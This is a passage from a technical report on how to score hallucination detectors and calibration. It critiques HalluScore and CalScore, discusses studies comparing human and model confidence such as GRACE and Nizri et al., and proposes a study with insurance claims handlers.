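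Wrong labels do similar damage when developers use them to train or recalibrate a detector. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels used to train and recalibrate a classifier. With clean labels, the classifier's average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. With 10% of labels wrong, its average confidence was 4.6 points below its accuracy, but ECE hardly changed, from 7.0% to 6.4%. The experiment used one run at each error rate, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

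Scores that punish confident errors heavily need especially accurate labels, as Estienne and colleagues found when they replaced automatic labels with their own.

### Do people rank outputs the way a score does?

HalluScore is sometimes presented as a hallucination score validated by experts. Cherif introduced it in an earlier version of HalluScan, which had 24 questions instead of 150. It combines three properties of a response:

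HalluScore = (1 − e)^0.4 × s^0.3 × (1 − f)^0.3.

Here e is the share of claims that contradict verified facts, f is the share that can't be traced to any source, and s is the average similarity between the response's sentences. A response that repeated one false sentence would therefore get the highest possible s. The formula has no term for confidence. HalluScore rates responses, not detectors, and HalluScan reports ECE separately. Even perfect agreement between HalluScore and experts would therefore not be evidence about whether a calibration-aware score agrees with human judgement.

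The agreement was also modest. Experts rated the quality of responses on a five-point scale, and HalluScore's correlation with their ratings was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variance. The share of contradicted claims alone had a correlation of 0.32. If the 0.41 correlation is based on 24 ratings, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.70. Cherif also chose the weights to maximise agreement with experts, although on separate validation data.

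The later version of HalluScan, with 600 responses, replaces the expert ratings with automatic measures of quality. HalluScore's correlation with these measures is 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variance. The correlation was −0.21 before Cherif reversed the detectors whose scores ran in the wrong direction. The figure of 0.41 therefore only weakly supports HalluScore, even as a measure of response quality.

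Few studies compare a calibration-aware score with human ratings, and there seem to be none for hallucination detectors. SHROOM measures how well a detector's scores correlate with the share of annotators who labelled an output a hallucination, but it doesn't measure which detector people find more useful.

The closest test is *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), which trained one neural network to forecast rain and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Recalibration cut ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, with almost no change in accuracy. In the rain experiment, 30 online workers tested each of five versions of the forecasts. For each of 20 days, they saw a probability of rain, said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, learned whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the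 system.

Recalibration made no apparent difference to reported trust in either experiment. But 20 days are too few to notice the improvement, so this result doesn't show that people are indifferent to calibration. Recalibration had reduced the average error by only 8 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the share of rainy days in a sample of 20 by about 11 points if it rains on half of all days.

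Nizri and colleagues made recalibrated probabilities more extreme because people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher. If people act on a stated 90% as though it were 80%, a system that estimates 80% can show 90%. People's decisions followed the forecasts most closely with this adjustment, but a benchmark would give the adjusted probabilities a worse Brier score.

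### Do people make the same confidence errors?

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in live quiz contests. Expert writers produced 243 questions, each a series of progressively easier clues. A moderator reads the clues aloud, and a team can interrupt at any point to answer. In the paper's example, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong early one loses 5, so a team needs to judge how sure it is. The 93 matches involved 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B.

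The best quarter of the human teams interrupted correctly at more than twice the rate of the best model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than people did, especially early in a question. In a separate survey, 15 players gave an answer after every clue and said whether they would have interrupted. When their answers were right, people would have interrupted more than half the time for most of the question, and the models less than 45% of the time. Many of these people were less accurate than the best models, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference.

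Part of the gap between humans and models may come from the thresholds. Sung and colleagues set the confidence at which each model would interrupt based on older questions that weren't written to fool models, and thresholds often transfer badly between datasets. People never stated a probability, so nobody can compute their ECE or Brier score. The researchers conclude that humans are generally better calibrated, but the contests measured how well people decide when to answer.

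The paper also proposes CalScore, which uses the human results to weight a model's errors. For each question,

CalScore = 1 − r(average of (1 − h) × g × c).

At each clue, g is 1 if the model's answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and c is the model's confidence. The weight h is the share of human interruptions up to that clue that were correct, and r rescales the average to between 0 and 1. A lower score is better. A confident error therefore raises the score more at clues where people don't know the answer either and are less likely to notice the mistake.

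The confidence scores in the next table come from the probabilities of the words in each answer. The unadjusted error is the same formula without the human weight.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | Unadjusted error | CalScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.654 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.323 | 0.339 | 0.651 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.672 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.302 | 0.397 | 0.675 | 0.718 |
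| Mistral-7B | 0.553 | 0.677 | 0.766 | 0.846 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.825 | 0.921 |

The human weight swaps the first two models and leaves the rest in order. When the models state their confidence in words, it changes no ranks. Every model scores worse with the weight, which Sung and colleagues take as evidence of errors that other measures overlook. The formula supports a narrower reading, because the score gets worse whenever a model's confident right answers come mainly at the later clues, where h is high and right answers earn little credit.

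CalScore isn't proper either. If a model is right 80% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.8 gives an average g × c of 0.48, while stating 1 gives 0.60, so the score rewards overstated confidence.

All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how current models compare with people. The results also depend on the human players, who were experienced at quizzes but varied widely in skill. A less expert group would need more clues to know the answers, which would give more weight to errors at the later clues.

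### What could agreement with people show?

The Brier score is mathematically proven to be proper, so a survey of human judgements can't show otherwise. Even if people preferred B to A because 0.99 sounds more helpful than 0.8, acting on B's probabilities would still do them more harm when a missed hallucination has serious consequences.

But the link between a proper score and a user's losses assumes that the user acts on the probability as stated. Software that sends every output above a threshold to a reviewer does this, but the forecast experiments suggest that people don't. Nizri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which overstating a model's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. It is therefore unclear whether a better score leads to better decisions when people read the detector's probabilities.

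The proof also doesn't provide the labels or determine how much a confident error should count. The Brier and log scores are both proper, yet they rank B and C in opposite orders. Sung and colleagues' idea of giving more weight to errors that people can't spot is a reasonable way to bring in human evidence. A benchmark could weight the Brier score this way and keep it proper, as long as an output's weight gives no further information about whether it contains a hallucination.

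One study could test the labels, the weights and the effect on decisions in a single setting, such as insurance staff who use a model to summarise claims:

1. Draw 1,000 summaries at random. Three people label each one using the source documents and a written definition of hallucination, and then discuss the cases on which they disagree. The researchers compare the benchmark's automatic labels with these, separately for hallucinated and sound summaries and for each range of detector scores.
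2. Claims handlers estimate the loss from releasing each hallucinated summary and record how long a check takes. The ratio of the two costs gives a threshold for each case, and the spread of thresholds determines the weights in the score.
3. Other handlers decide whether to release or check each summary, with a detector's probability beside it. The researchers randomly assign them to different detectors, each in an overconfident and a recalibrated version that rank the summaries in the same order. Handlers earn more if their decisions lead to smaller losses.
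4. The researchers test which score best predicts the handlers' actual losses: AUROC, the ordinary Brier score, the log score or the score with the weights from step 2.

Since the two versions of a detector have the same AUROC, any consistent difference in losses between them must come from the probabilities. With the earlier losses of 1 for a check and 20 for a released hallucination, people who followed the probabilities would lose an average of 1 per output with A and 2.5 with B. About 120 independent decisions with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. If the losses were equal, the handlers might have ignored the probabilities or learned to discount them, and the record of which summaries they checked would help to show which.
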